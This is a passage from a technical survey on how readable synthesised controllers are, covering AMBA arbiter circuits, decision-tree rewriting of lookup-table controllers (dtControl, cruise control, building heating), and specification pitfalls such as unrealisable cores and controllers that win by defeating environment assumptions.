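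The growth is also irregular. Synthesis was faster for ten masters than for nine, and the arbiter for nine masters was smaller than the one for eight. Bloem and colleagues write that they do not know the reason for either result. An inspector is unlikely to be able to explain the individual gates if the tool's builders can't explain the size of its circuits.

### From winning moves to gates

The tool first computes the winning positions, as in the lift game, and keeps the intermediate results. For each goal, these results group positions into layers, starting with those closest to the goal. The usual GR(1) strategy then uses three kinds of move: switching to the next goal, stepping to a layer nearer the current goal, or keeping the play where one of the environment's conditions stays false. An engineer could still follow the controller in this form, because every move has a purpose.

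Next, the tool merges the three kinds of move into a single relation, which lists the legal combinations of current values, new inputs and new outputs. It stores the relation as a binary decision diagram (BDD), which tests one bit after another in a fixed order and merges any identical parts of the graph. The size of the diagram depends heavily on the order of the bits, and the tool spends most of its time rearranging them. The order that gives the smallest diagram need not make sense to a person. For example, the choice of the next master may be spread over several bits, with tests of unrelated signals in between. The diagram also no longer records which kind of move a combination came from.

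The relation usually permits several outputs for the same input, but a circuit has to produce exactly one. The tool therefore fixes the output bits one at a time. For each bit, it computes which inputs allow a 1 and which allow a 0. Where an input allows both, the tool chooses a value that helps keep the bit's function small. It then substitutes that function into the relation and goes on to the next bit.

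A single round of a two-client arbiter shows how a synthesis tool can settle a choice that the requirements leave open. Suppose the arbiter must grant exactly one client if any client is requesting, and may never grant a client that isn't requesting. The only open case is when both clients request. If the tool begins with g₁, the grant to client 1, then g₁ must be 1 when only client 1 requests, must be 0 when client 1 doesn't request, and may be either when both do. The smallest function that fits is g₁ = r₁, a wire from client 1's request. That leaves g₂ = r₂ ∧ ¬r₁. Client 1 now has priority over client 2, because its output was computed first and a wire is smaller than a gate. If the tool had begun with g₂, client 2 would have priority. Nobody reading the finished circuit could tell that this was a free choice, because the gate that holds client 2 back looks the same as a gate that a requirement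 made necessary.

Finally, an optimiser rearranges the logic and maps it to standard components. The tool also removes any flip-flop (a one-bit memory) whose value it can compute from the others. This saves hardware, but a signal the engineer named in the specification may then exist only as a function of other signals.

The AMBA arbiter is a larger example of the same kind of free choice. It serves the masters in rotation, although this is not in the requirements. Bloem and colleagues explain that their algorithm builds a strategy that works through the goals in turn, and they add that rotation is the simplest fair scheme. The explanation is convincing, but it depends on knowing the algorithm. To check the arbiter itself, they connected it to hand-written masters and clients, and it worked without problems.

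### Changing the specification or the architecture

Much of the circuit's size comes from how the requirements are written. In *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification*, Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger (2010) rewrote the arbiter's specification with nine assumptions and twelve guarantees. They added a signal for the type of the current transfer, which made two of the auxiliary variables redundant. They report that synthesis time and gate count both fell by an order of magnitude. If that reduction in gate count held at ten masters, the circuit would still be about ten times the size of the hand-written one.

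The arbiter's guarantees now depend on nine assumptions instead of four, including that no transfer takes place while no master is requesting the bus. Someone has to check that the real masters and slaves meet these assumptions, and the lower gate count does not reflect that extra work.

*Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) replaces the central arbiter with a synthesised process that can be copied for each additional master. The copies coordinate by passing a token round a ring. The method relies on cutoff results, which are theorems that extend a solution for a small ring to rings of every size. The total circuit size grows only linearly with the number of masters. Synthesis was still hard, and the tool found no solution for the ordinary process within five hours when the problem was not split into parts.

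This result seems to me the most promising for an inspector, because adding a master does not change how much there is to read.

The rotation is also easier to find there, because the token visibly travels round the ring. The approach works only for systems that can coordinate in this way.

### Fewer states and fewer loops

Bounded synthesis is another way to get smaller controllers. The tool looks for a correct controller with one state, then with two, and so on, and stops at the first success, so the result has the fewest states possible. For each size, it gives a satisfiability solver a Boolean formula whose unknowns encode the controller's transitions, its outputs and a proof that the controller is correct.

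In *Bounded Cycle Synthesis*, Finkbeiner and Klein (2016) also limit the number of cycles. A cycle is a route through the state graph that returns to its starting state without visiting any other state twice. To count cycles, the method starts from one state, follows every route that doesn't repeat a state, and notes which routes lead back to the start. It then deletes that state and repeats the count from another, until no states are left. The solver must supply this count along with the controller and keep it within the bound.

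Their worked comparison is TBURST4, a component of the AMBA bus controller:

| Method | States | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| standard synthesis with Acacia+ | 14 | 61 |
| bounded synthesis | 7 | 19 |
| bounded cycle synthesis | 7 | 7 |

Seven cycles is the minimum for this component. The controllers in the bottom two rows both have seven states but differ by twelve cycles, so minimising states doesn't determine the number of cycles. Finkbeiner and Klein write that current tools "fail miserably at producing readable code". They argue that programs are easier to read than state graphs because constructs such as while-loops enforce a simple cycle structure. They also prove that a specification can require a number of cycles triply exponential in its length, while the bound on states is doubly exponential.

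The graph with 7 cycles is plausibly easier to follow than the one with 61, because a reader has fewer routes to trace. But the argument for counting cycles is theoretical, and one step in the proof shows how the count can mislead. Suppose every controller for a specification has a cycle through n states, and add the requirement G(a ↔ X b), which makes output b repeat input a one step later. The controller must now remember the last value of a, so each state on the cycle comes in two versions. Each way of choosing between the versions gives a different cycle, so there are at least 2ⁿ cycles. A cycle of seven states becomes at least 128 cycles, although the new behaviour can be described in one short sentence. Most readers would find the delay trivial if it were drawn as a separate one-bit component.

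The count also ignores the conditions on the transitions. Two controllers can each have seven states and seven cycles, while one changes state on simple tests and the other on long combinations of signals. Reducing one measure can increase another. Bloem and colleagues found that merging redundant states in their controllers made the BDDs larger, so they had to choose between fewer states and smaller BDDs.

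A simple structure also does not guarantee that the controller does what the user wanted. For the three original arbiter formulas, the arbiter that alternates grants and ignores its clients has two states and one cycle, and no correct controller has fewer states or cycles. Anyone who looks at this arbiter will notice the fault immediately, whereas the unrequested grants in a fifteen-state program are easier to miss. Small controllers can therefore help people find weak requirements, although minimisation does not strengthen them.

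The number of states and cycles is therefore a reasonable proxy for readability when comparing controllers built from the same small specification. Showing that it tracks readability would require testing readers on the 19-cycle and 7-cycle versions of TBURST4. The method also can't handle specifications as large as those Acacia+ can, and Finkbeiner and Klein suggest dividing a system into modules small enough to inspect comfortably. The inspector would still have to understand how the modules work together.

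### Gate counts in competitions and current tools

Since 2014, synthesis tools have competed in the Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP), which began with roughly 500 benchmark problems. *The First Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2014)* (2015) lists 108 versions of the AMBA arbiter among them. These versions differ in the number of masters and in how the organisers translated the requirements. Each file encodes its problem as a circuit and includes the original requirements as human-readable comments.

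The competition measures the quality of a solution mainly by its size in AND gates, which proved difficult to turn into a ranking. *The Reactive Synthesis Competition* (2016) explains that when the organisers compared solutions with one another, adding a tool could change the order of the rest. Size also had little effect on the result because the score depended mostly on the number of problems solved. In 2016 the organisers got more meaningful results by measuring the controller alone, without the circuit that encodes the specification. Their report notes that reactive systems have many other natural quality measures.

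*The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (2022), which covers the competitions from 2018 to 2021, found more tools solving more benchmarks every year. It compares the tools' running times and the total number of AND gates in their output, including on two families of arbiters. The gate counts show which tools produce compact hardware, but not whether an engineer could explain what the gates do.

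*Dissecting ltlsynt*, by Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues, describes how the tool ltlsynt turns a specification into a circuit. The tool first splits the specification, where it can, into parts with separate outputs. It then turns each part into a game and extracts a state machine from the winning strategy. If the strategy allows more than one value for an output, the machine can leave that output open. The tool uses this freedom to merge states, then encodes the result using AND gates, negations and one-bit memories.

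Their example has one input a, one output x and the requirement a ↔ F x, which means that x must be true at some point if a is true at the first step, and must never be true otherwise. The machine extracted from the strategy has three states and reads a once. If a is true, the machine sets x to true for that step and allows either value afterwards. If a is false, it keeps x false forever. This is close to how a person would explain the requirement.

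The reduced machine has two states and needs one bit of memory. It keeps x true for as long as a stays true, and sets x to false forever once a becomes false. This is correct and smaller, but x now depends on a at every step until a first becomes false, even though only the first value of a matters to the requirement. An engineer who saw only the reduced machine would probably conclude that x was required to switch off when a does.

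## Lookup-table controllers rewritten as decision trees

The arbiters described so far read signals that are either true or false, but a controller for a car or a heating system has to respond to speeds, distances and temperatures. Synthesis tools usually deliver such a controller as a lookup table, with one row for each state of the discrete abstraction and a list of the actions that are safe there. One standard benchmark is a cruise control that makes a car brake, coast or accelerate at each step so that it never hits the car in front. Its table covers 295,615 states, so although each row is easy to read, a person could not work out from the rows how the car will drive.

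Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) present *dtControl*, a tool that turns a controller's lookup table into a decision tree. Each inner node holds a yes-or-no question about the state, and the answer determines the next node. Every path ends in a leaf that lists the permitted actions. The tool can also export the tree as nested if-statements in C, which suits the small processors that often run these controllers.

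### From rows to questions about speed and distance

A state of the cruise control consists of the car's own speed, the speed of the car in front and the gap between them. dtControl starts with all the rows in one group. If they all permit the same actions, the group becomes a leaf. Otherwise the tool splits the group with a question such as "is the gap at most 20?" and repeats the procedure on both parts.

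The tool chooses the question that leaves the parts least mixed, measured by their average entropy weighted by size. A group's entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the different sets of permitted actions in it, where p is the fraction of rows with that set. It is 0 when all the rows agree and 1 for an even mixture of two sets. Suppose a group has four rows that permit only braking and four that permit anything. A question about the gap might separate three of the unrestricted rows from the other five. The three have entropy 0 and the five have entropy 0.72, so the weighted average is 0.45. A question about speed might give two groups of four, each mixed three to one, with an average of 0.81, so the tool would choose the question about the gap.

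When each question tests a single variable, the cruise-control tree has 494 leaves, far fewer than the table's 295,615 rows but still too many to take in. Whether it is safe to accelerate depends on the gap and both speeds together, so questions about one variable at a time can follow the boundary between safe and unsafe states only in small steps.

Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2021), in *dtControl 2.0*, therefore let the user supply formulas from physics. If both cars hold their accelerations for t seconds, the new gap is

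d + (v_f − v_o)·t + ½(a_f − a_o)·t²

where d is the present gap, v and a are speed and acceleration, and the subscripts f and o mean the front car and our own. In the worst case the front car brakes hard. To find out whether accelerating is safe, we suppose that our car accelerates for one step and then brakes until both cars are at minimum speed, and check that the gap stays above the safety threshold. In this model, braking and accelerating change the speed by 2 per second, and the minimum speed is −6, so the cars can reverse. If a step lasts one second and both cars are travelling at 4, accelerating uses up 22 units of the gap, coasting uses up 10, and braking uses up none. At these speeds, accelerating is therefore safe only if the gap exceeds the threshold by more than 22.

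The resulting tree has five questions and six leaves, and it keeps every permitted action from a 418-megabyte table. Its root tests whether accelerating is safe, and the next question tests whether coasting is safe. The other three deal with cars already at minimum or maximum speed. An engineer can compare these questions directly with her own idea of safe driving.

The tool did not discover the physics, though, because somebody has to propose the form of the question. A user can leave some numbers open, as in d + (v_o − v_f)·c₀ > c₁, and let the tool fit them, or try several questions and see how well each one splits the rows. The most readable tree therefore still depends on a person who already understands what the controller should be doing.

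### Using the freedom to choose among safe actions

Many rows permit more than one action. Determinisation keeps only one action in each row, so more rows have the same action and the tree shrinks. dtControl's method, MaxFreq, counts how often each action occurs in a group of rows and gives each row the most frequent of its permitted actions. It counts again after each split.

For the cruise control, MaxFreq produces a tree with one question and two leaves. When Ashok and colleagues instead picked a permitted action at random in each row, the tree had 382,737 nodes, more than the number of rows in the table. The size of the tree depends heavily on how the tool chooses among the actions that the requirements allow.

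The tiny tree makes the car brake until it reaches minimum speed. This is safe, but the car was also meant to stay close to the one in front. In 2020, Ashok and colleagues wrote that a very small tree had revealed a bug in the model by showing the car braking even when the front car was far away. In 2021, they seem to credit the 11-node tree with revealing a bug instead. The later account is more convincing, because determinisation can produce needless braking even from a correct model.

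Their best example is a controller for a building with ten rooms and two heaters. The table has 26,244 states, and the tree that keeps all permitted actions has 8,649 leaves. MaxFreq reduces the tree to four leaves. Its C code shows that each heater is on exactly when the temperature of one particular room is at most 20.625 degrees, so the controller amounts to two thermostats. Ashok and colleagues point out that the building needs temperature sensors in only two of its ten rooms, which would be hard to guess from the table.

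Not every controller shrinks like this:

| Controller | States in the table | Leaves, all permitted actions kept | Leaves, one action per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| power converter | 593,089 | 136 | 5 |
| helicopter | 280,539 | 3,174 | 115 |
| traffic | 16,639,662 | 6,287 | 98 |
| truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |
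| vehicle | 48,018 | 6,619 | – |
| aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | – |

All these trees use questions about single variables. The tables for the vehicle and the aircraft already have only one action per state, so the trees can't be made smaller by choosing among actions. The aircraft tree has about one leaf for every five states, and questions that combine several variables only reduce it to 407,523 leaves. A BDD of the aircraft controller has fewer nodes than the tree, and for the truck the best BDD has about a quarter as many nodes as the MaxFreq tree.

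The 2021 version determinises better because it takes the question into account when choosing actions. It cut the helicopter tree from 221 nodes to 123, but the truck's tree still had 31,499. In the extreme case where every state needs a different action, a tree needs a leaf for each state, whichever questions it uses.

### Trees for reactive synthesis and diagrams with shared parts

Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2018), in *Strategy Representation by Decision Trees in Reactive Synthesis*, used decision trees to represent controllers that play against an adversarial environment. The controllers' states are strings of bits, and the usual way of choosing a tree's questions can fail on them. If an action is right exactly when two bits are equal, asking about either bit alone splits the states into two groups, and the action is right for half the states in each. In such cases, their algorithm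 looks ahead and scores pairs of successive questions.

One of their benchmarks is a scheduler for a washing system whose tanks share water pipes. The tree was smaller than the BDD in all 394 cases where a controller existed, and on average about a quarter of the size. In another 12 cases no controller could meet the requirements, so the tree represented the environment's winning strategy instead. The trees they list for these cases contain one question per tank, while the BDDs have up to 554 nodes. A tree that small could help an engineer see why a specification is unrealisable. For two tanks, the controllers' trees for different filling delays differed only in their numbers, so a reader who understands one can follow the others.

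In 925 of 976 games built from random LTL formulas, the tree was smaller than the BDD. But people probably couldn't read these trees. The states of such a game come from an automaton, and the translation tool just numbers them, so a tree may ask about the third bit of a state number, which means nothing to a reader, rather than about something recognisable like a water tank. Encoding the internal structure of each state, including the formula it stands for, made the trees about a fifth smaller on average.

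A tree can also repeat the same series of questions in several branches. A BDD avoids this repetition, but it needs at least five single-bit tests for a comparison such as "temperature at most 19". Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025) combine the two forms in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*. They take the questions from a dtControl tree, put them in a fixed order and merge identical parts. Their tool also finds and removes impossible routes that the fixed order can create, such as one on which the temperature is at most 19 but not at most 20.

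They report that these diagrams have on average 16% fewer questions than the trees. Of the 25 controllers they tested, the diagram was smaller for eight, the same size for eight and larger for nine. Most of the reduction comes from the ten-room controller, where the number of questions fell from 8,648 to 344. Without it, the average reduction is about 4%. For the cruise control, the number fell only from 493 to 476.

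Chakraborty and colleagues argue that sharing parts makes a controller easier to understand, just as avoiding duplicated code does for a program. That is plausible when the shared part has a meaning of its own. But many routes may lead to the same node in a diagram, so a reader no longer knows which earlier answers apply there, whereas each leaf of a tree has exactly one route, which the reader can treat as a rule. In their largest diagram for one communication protocol, more than 80% of the 34,572 nodes can be reached from at least two others.

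### Which guarantees survive the rewriting

An exact tree permits the same actions as the table in every state the table covers, so the original proof still applies. Brázdil and colleagues prove that their algorithm always ends with such a tree. An engineer can check the conversion by running every row of the table through the tree, which takes about 300,000 lookups for the cruise control.

The guarantee covers only the states in the table. If a disturbance pushes the system into a state with no row, a lookup fails visibly, but a tree still returns an action, with no sign that it is unproven. Chakraborty and colleagues make their diagrams smaller by assigning the missing states whichever outputs save the most nodes.

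A determinised tree still satisfies every safety property, because each action it keeps was safe in the original table. However, Ashok and colleagues warn that liveness properties can fail. For example, if a table permits a robot either to wait or to move towards its goal, and the tool keeps only "wait", the robot never arrives. They suggest avoiding this during synthesis by permitting only actions that make progress towards the goal.

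The proof that a lookup table is correct doesn't cover a tree that only approximates the table. In machine learning, people usually accept some errors in return for a smaller tree, but a tree that was right in 99.9% of the cruise-control states would still be wrong in nearly 300, and any of those errors might cause a crash. The engineer has to verify the tree itself or use it in a way that doesn't rely on its accuracy.

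### The magic book

*Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues, 2020) uses decision trees to approximate a neural network that drives a taxi on a ten-by-ten grid with three passengers, a problem with almost 10⁸ states. The researchers trained the network, which they call the wizard, by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. They then recorded its choices in 1,000 simulated runs and fitted a decision tree, or a small group of trees that vote, to the records. They call this approximate copy the magic book. A single tree ten questions deep collected 147 passengers on average in 1,000 steps, compared with 159 for the network.

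Next they required the taxi to reach a petrol station every 30 steps, which the network had never learned to do. They built a synthesis game in which the environment's move shows which leaf of the tree applies and which action the tree recommends. The controller may take any action, but it scores a point whenever it follows the recommendation. Synthesis then looks for a controller that guarantees as many points as possible while always meeting the requirement.

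The proof holds however badly the tree imitates the network, because the tree's recommendation affects only the score. The synthesised taxi collected 122 passengers on average and visited the petrol station as required. Ordinary synthesis would have produced a taxi that visits the station but collects no passengers. Copying the network more closely did not guarantee a better result. A group of five trees imitated the network better than the single tree did and collected 154 passengers, but the controller synthesised from that group collected only 96.

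In their other synthesis example, the accuracy of the tree does matter. A bus must travel between two stops without hitting a taxi. No controller can guarantee this against a hostile taxi, which could park at a stop, so they assume that the taxi follows the tree. If the network is driving the taxi instead, the proof does not cover the moves where the network and the tree differ.

They also searched the magic book for faults. A standard solver found thousands of runs with a chosen property within minutes, whereas a two-step search on the network timed out after 20 minutes. Between 77% and 90% of the runs found in the magic book also occurred with the network. The search found a loop in which the taxi never collects anyone, which many simulations had missed. But if the search finds no fault in the tree, the network may still have one. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest a magic book that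 gives a set of actions for each state, always including the network's choice, but they left building one to future work.

### Whether small trees are understandable

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues say the magic book is far too large for a person to reason about, and they count a tree as small only if it is at most four questions deep. Such a tree has at most 16 leaves, while one ten questions deep can have 1,024. None of the trees in the table above that keep all permitted actions comes close to this standard. The cruise-control tree built on physical formulas has six leaves, which is within the 16-leaf limit.

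How hard a tree is to inspect depends on its questions as well as its number of leaves. Questions that combine variables reduce the ten-room tree from 8,649 leaves to 67 without discarding any permitted action, but a single question may then involve a weighted sum of ten temperatures. Ashok and colleagues acknowledge that such sums can make a tree harder to explain. dtControl 2.0 therefore lets the user penalise complicated questions, so that the tool chooses one only if it splits the rows, for example, twice as well as a simple one.

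A readable tree may also lack the information its reader wants. The taxi's tree gives the next direction to drive in, but a person would rather know which passenger the taxi will collect next. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues fitted a separate small tree to 1,200 examples to show that. The ten-room tree shows when each heater is on, but not why two thermostats are enough to keep the other eight rooms within range. The synthesis procedure established that two are enough, but the tree does not include the reasoning.

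The evidence that people understand these trees is anecdotal. The experiments compare sizes and running times, and Chakraborty and colleagues judge explainability by the number of nodes and how many of them are shared. Ashok and colleagues mention the bug they found in the cruise-control model and a report that dtControl had been similarly useful in manufacturing. In their 2021 paper, they also misread a tree. In a small cruise-control example, they follow one state to a leaf labelled with braking and coasting, but conclude that the car may brake, coast or accelerate. This is probably a slip, but it adds acceleration, the one action that could cause a collision. The people who found the bug had also built the tool and knew the model well, so their success is weak evidence that an engineer seeing the tree for the first time in a safety review would understand it.

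## Student robot projects and requirements that are accepted but wrong

Most of the people who inspected controllers in the cases so far had helped to build the tools. In *Using Reactive Synthesis*, Ma’ayan and Maoz (2023) followed newcomers, 20 undergraduates in a 13-week class. The students wrote requirements, synthesised controllers from them and ran the controllers in simulation. They used Spectra, a specification language and toolset for GR(1) synthesis from Maoz's group.

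The students were near the end of their degrees, and more than half already had student jobs as software engineers. The class taught them what Spectra's constructs mean but deliberately left out LTL, GR(1) and the synthesis algorithms. After four weeks of introduction, they worked in pairs on four tasks: a robot that drives to a target around fixed obstacles, a patrolling robot, a vacuum cleaner that manages its own energy, and the traffic lights of a junction with pedestrians, bad weather and emergency vehicles. The median specification was 47 lines for the first task and about 200 for the last. Ma'ayan and Maoz analysed 599 versions of 88 specifications, along with 2,809 chat messages.

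Spectra rejected the students' unrealisable specifications but gave no warning when a realisable one was wrong, so the study can count only the rejected specifications with any precision. They made up 12% of the specifications the students committed to their project archives, and unrealisability came up 242 times in the students' messages and logs. The students probably wrote unrealisable specifications more often than the 12% suggests, because each pair could run the check before committing anything.

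Students found that a specification could easily become unrealisable. One pair added a guarantee that a tank counter may change only in certain situations, which made their specification unrealisable, and they never found out how to fix it. Four of the ten pairs started adding requirements in small steps and checking after each step, so that they knew which addition had caused a problem.

### What a tool returns when it rejects a specification

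A tool can explain a rejection with an unrealisable core or a counterstrategy. An unrealisable core is a conflicting subset of the guarantees, like the ones in the arbiter with an access signal. It is minimal if dropping any one of its guarantees makes the rest realisable. A counterstrategy is a winning strategy for the environment. At each step, the environment chooses inputs in response to the controller's outputs so that the assumptions hold but every controller eventually violates a guarantee.

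Maoz and Ringert (2018), in *On the Software Engineering Challenges of Applying Reactive Synthesis to Robotics*, give an example from a Lego forklift. Its specification requires the robot to stop whenever someone presses the emergency button. Suppose an engineer adds that it must drive forward whenever there is no obstacle. With simplified names, the two guarantees are:

- G(emergency → stopped)
- G(¬obstacle → forward)

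These two formulas are a minimal core, no matter how many other guarantees the specification contains. The counterstrategy needs only one move, pressing the button while the way is clear. The engineer can see from either the core or the counterstrategy that she forgot to make an exception for emergencies.

Kress-Gazit and Torfah draw the counterstrategy for the arbiter with an access signal. Its inputs don't depend on what the arbiter does, so a single fixed sequence of inputs, called a countertrace, would explain the problem just as well. But some unrealisable specifications have no countertrace, such as the one requiring a door to be open exactly when someone will press the button at the next step. For any fixed sequence of presses, some sequence of door positions satisfies this requirement. To force a violation, the environment's input has to depend on the door, with a press at the next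 step if the door is closed and no press if it is open.

Small cores helped the students a great deal. One pair working on the junction wanted to guarantee that cars eventually get to drive. The first core showed that permanent fog would prevent this, so they added the assumption GF ¬fog. Spectra rejected the specification again because of permanent roadworks, so they added GF ¬roadworks. A third core led them to the case where fog and roadworks alternate, so that both assumptions hold but the road is never clear. They needed the assumption GF(¬fog ∧ ¬roadworks).

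As the specifications grew, so did the explanations of why no controller existed, which can be as hard to read as a controller. One pair of students got a core of 14 statements spread over the whole specification, and each check took at least half an hour. Another pair got a counterstrategy with more than 200 states, gave up trying to understand it and changed tactics. Some pairs went back to disabling paragraphs of the specification by hand and restoring them in different orders until the conflict reappeared.

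Tools can also propose repairs. *Symbolic Repairs for GR(1) Specifications* presents two algorithms that infer new assumptions to make a specification realisable. One can suggest many repairs but may miss some, while the other always finds a repair but suggests only one. Both use only the formulas, so someone still has to check whether the real environment satisfies the new assumptions.

### Robots that ask about impossible instructions

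People who give a robot orders in English can't be expected to read a core. Kress-Gazit and Torfah describe a game for such users, who play as the robot against a hostile environment and learn from losing why the task is impossible. In *Resolving Ambiguity via Dialogue to Correct Unsynthesizable Controllers for Free-Flying Robots*, Rosser, Arkin and colleagues (2023) let the robot ask the user a question.

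Their robot is a simulated Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies around inside the International Space Station. Its initial model of the station includes three modules, Kibo, Harmony and Columbus, but not how they connect. In one scenario, the robot is in Kibo. The user tells it that Kibo is connected to Harmony, then orders it to Columbus. Synthesis fails because the robot has no information about a way into Columbus.

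The program now goes through the possible connections one at a time. It adds each to a copy of the robot's map, writes a new specification and checks whether a controller exists. If one does, it asks the user whether the connection is real. The robot first asked about a passage directly from Kibo to Columbus, and the user said no. It then asked about one between Harmony and Columbus. The user said yes, and the robot flew through Harmony to Columbus. The failed synthesis and the search for the first candidate took about five and a half seconds, and wording the question took another one and a half.

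This is a sensible use of a failed synthesis, because the program asks only about facts that would make the task possible. But it considers only connections between modules, and only one missing fact at a time. If the user had mentioned neither connection, the robot could have asked only about the direct passage, and after a "no" it would have had no questions left. The program's language model learned from 15 sentences containing 16 different words, and the paper demonstrates the program in three scenarios rather than in a trial with users.

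The user's answer also becomes part of the model on which the proof relies. A mistaken "yes" to the first question would have given the robot a controller that is correct for a space station with a different layout. The robot asks questions only when synthesis fails, so if a user names the wrong module and the robot can reach it, the robot will fly there.

*INPROVF* (2025) deals with failures at a later stage, using large language models to repair a robot's controller after the environment has violated an assumption during execution.

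### A controller that wins by defeating an assumption

For example, a delivery robot might share a doorway with people. The environment sets the variable a, which is true when somebody walks through the doorway. The controller sets b, which is true when the robot stands in the doorway, and g, which is true when the robot delivers a parcel.

| Formula | Kind | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GF a | assumption | people keep walking through the doorway |
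| G(b → X ¬a) | assumption | if the robot is in the doorway, nobody walks through at the next step |
| GF g | guarantee | the robot keeps delivering parcels |

Each line is reasonable by itself. Together they form the implication

(GF a ∧ G(b → X ¬a)) → GF g

Suppose a controller sets b to true and g to false at every step. Because b is always true, the second assumption requires a to be false at every step after the first. If nobody walks through the doorway after the first step, GF a is false. If somebody pushes past the robot anyway, the second assumption is false. Either way, the left side of the implication is false, so the whole implication is true. The controller is therefore correct by construction, even though the robot blocks the doorway forever and never delivers a parcel.

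These formulas also allow a useful controller, which stays out of the doorway and delivers a parcel at every step. A synthesis tool may return either controller. This is another choice that a correct specification leaves open, like the arbiter's order of priority, but here one option is useless.

Adding another goal doesn't help. GF ¬b, which requires the robot to keep leaving the doorway, would join GF g on the right side of the implication, which the blocking controller does not have to satisfy. A safety guarantee can help, depending on the tool. Conner, Luzier and colleagues (2026), in *Realizability Is Not Enough*, explain that slugs, a widely used GR(1) synthesiser, enforces safety guarantees even if the environment later violates a liveness assumption. With such a tool, G(b → X ¬b) would force the robot out of the doorway after one step, so people could get through again. This enforcement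 also limits the damage, since a robot that wins by defeating a liveness assumption stops doing its job but must still obey safety guarantees such as "never hit an obstacle".

The same thing happened with the real forklift. Maoz and Ringert's earlier *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) reports that the robot sometimes stopped and did not move again, because the controller could force the environment to violate an assumption. In their 2018 paper, they explain how this can happen. The specification assumes that a station does not appear or disappear while the robot stands still. An engineer might well add the assumption that the robot always eventually finds a station. The robot can then stop between two stations, where no station can appear until it moves, so the second assumption fails.

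The forklift's controller had 80 states, and each transition was annotated with the requirement it served, so Maoz and Ringert could trace the fault to the specification. Later versions were too large to inspect by hand. Maoz and Ringert suggest that this kind of error may be worse than unrealisability, because it goes unnoticed until someone tests or uses the robot.

The students also ran into this problem, though less often than unrealisability. One pair's specification was realisable, but when they ran the controller, it met none of their guarantees. Another pair had assumed that an engine fault disappears in the same step the robot reaches its base. The environment moves first in each step, so it has to set the fault signal before the robot moves. If it left the fault on, the robot could break the assumption by driving to its base. The pair found the mistake by rereading their simulation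 code and fixed it by delaying the repair by one step.

*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* accepts that a system should meet its guarantees whenever the assumptions hold, but calls this "a very incomplete notion of what is desirable". Several remedies try to complete it by changing either the specification or the synthesis.

### Checking whether the assumptions can be defeated

A specification is well-separated if no controller can force the environment to violate the assumptions. Conner and colleagues describe a simple test for this. The tool replaces the guarantees with an impossible goal, GF false, and solves the resulting GR(1) game. No controller can reach that goal, so one that still wins must do so by forcing the environment to violate the assumptions. In the doorway example, the robot also wins this game by standing in the doorway, so the specification is not well-separated.

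Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, built such a check and extended it to find a core, a minimal set of assumptions that a controller can defeat. In the doorway example, the core contains both assumptions, because without GF a nobody has to walk through, and without the other the robot cannot keep anybody out. They checked 79 specifications and found that the problem was common. According to *Spectra* (2019), the Spectra editor can highlight the core, and the engineer can also ask for a strategy that demonstrates the violation.

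The check takes about as much computation as one more synthesis, and finding a core takes several syntheses. Because the check applies to the specification rather than a particular controller, it also flags specifications from which the tool would have produced a good controller. The demonstration can be as hard to read as any other strategy. One pair of students received one with more than 150 states and found it "quite impossible to follow".

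After a warning, the engineer has to rewrite the assumption. For the doorway she could use GF(a ∨ b), meaning that people keep walking through unless the robot keeps standing there. A robot that stays in the doorway then satisfies the assumption, so it has to deliver parcels. The 2018 forklift specification includes the same kind of exception when it assumes that backing away or turning eventually clears the distance sensors, unless the forklift stops or drives forward. However, somebody has to think of the right exception, and a weaker assumption may leave other guarantees unrealisable.

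### Synthesis that leaves the environment a way to succeed

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) changes the algorithm instead. It requires the controller to be non-conflicting, meaning that at every point of every run, some continuation must still exist in which the environment meets its liveness assumptions. The blocking robot violates this condition after one step. An engineer cannot add the condition to the specification as another LTL formula, because it depends on which continuations remain possible at each point, and LTL formulas describe only single runs.

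The example is a maze with two rows and three columns. One robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and a second robot, which is part of the environment, must keep visiting the other two. Walls separate the rows except in the middle column, so both robots have to pass through it, and they cannot occupy the same cell. The specification assumes that the second robot keeps reaching its corners. Without this assumption, the second robot could stay in the middle column forever, and no controller could keep the first robot visiting both of its corners.

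With the standard algorithm, slugs produced a robot that waits until the other has moved up, drives into its lower left corner and stays there. If the other robot hesitates at the start, the first one parks in the middle column. Majumdar and colleagues added their algorithm to slugs and compared the two on larger mazes:

| Columns × rows | Standard synthesis | Environmentally friendly synthesis |
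|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Every controller in the middle column wins by blocking the other robot. The new algorithm has the same asymptotic complexity as the standard one, but in practice it was about ten times slower.

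The friendly controller is larger mostly because it does the job, while the standard one blocks the other robot instead. Majumdar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second robot that could jump over the first, which made blocking impossible. In the maze with 20 rows, the standard controller then needed 3,926 states and the friendly one 6,000. In the widest maze, though, the friendly controller was still about three times as large.

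As with the alternating arbiter, a tool that minimises the number of states would produce the unwanted controller, in this case the one that makes the robot block its neighbour. The friendly controller has 5,799 states, and hardly anyone could read them all to confirm that it behaves well.

The friendly controller also relies on the other robot being very flexible. It always leaves the other robot some route to its corners, but not necessarily one that the other robot can use. If the other robot has to return to the lower left to recharge before it goes to the upper right, the synthesised robot may be in the way. The proof doesn't cover this case because the model leaves out the battery.

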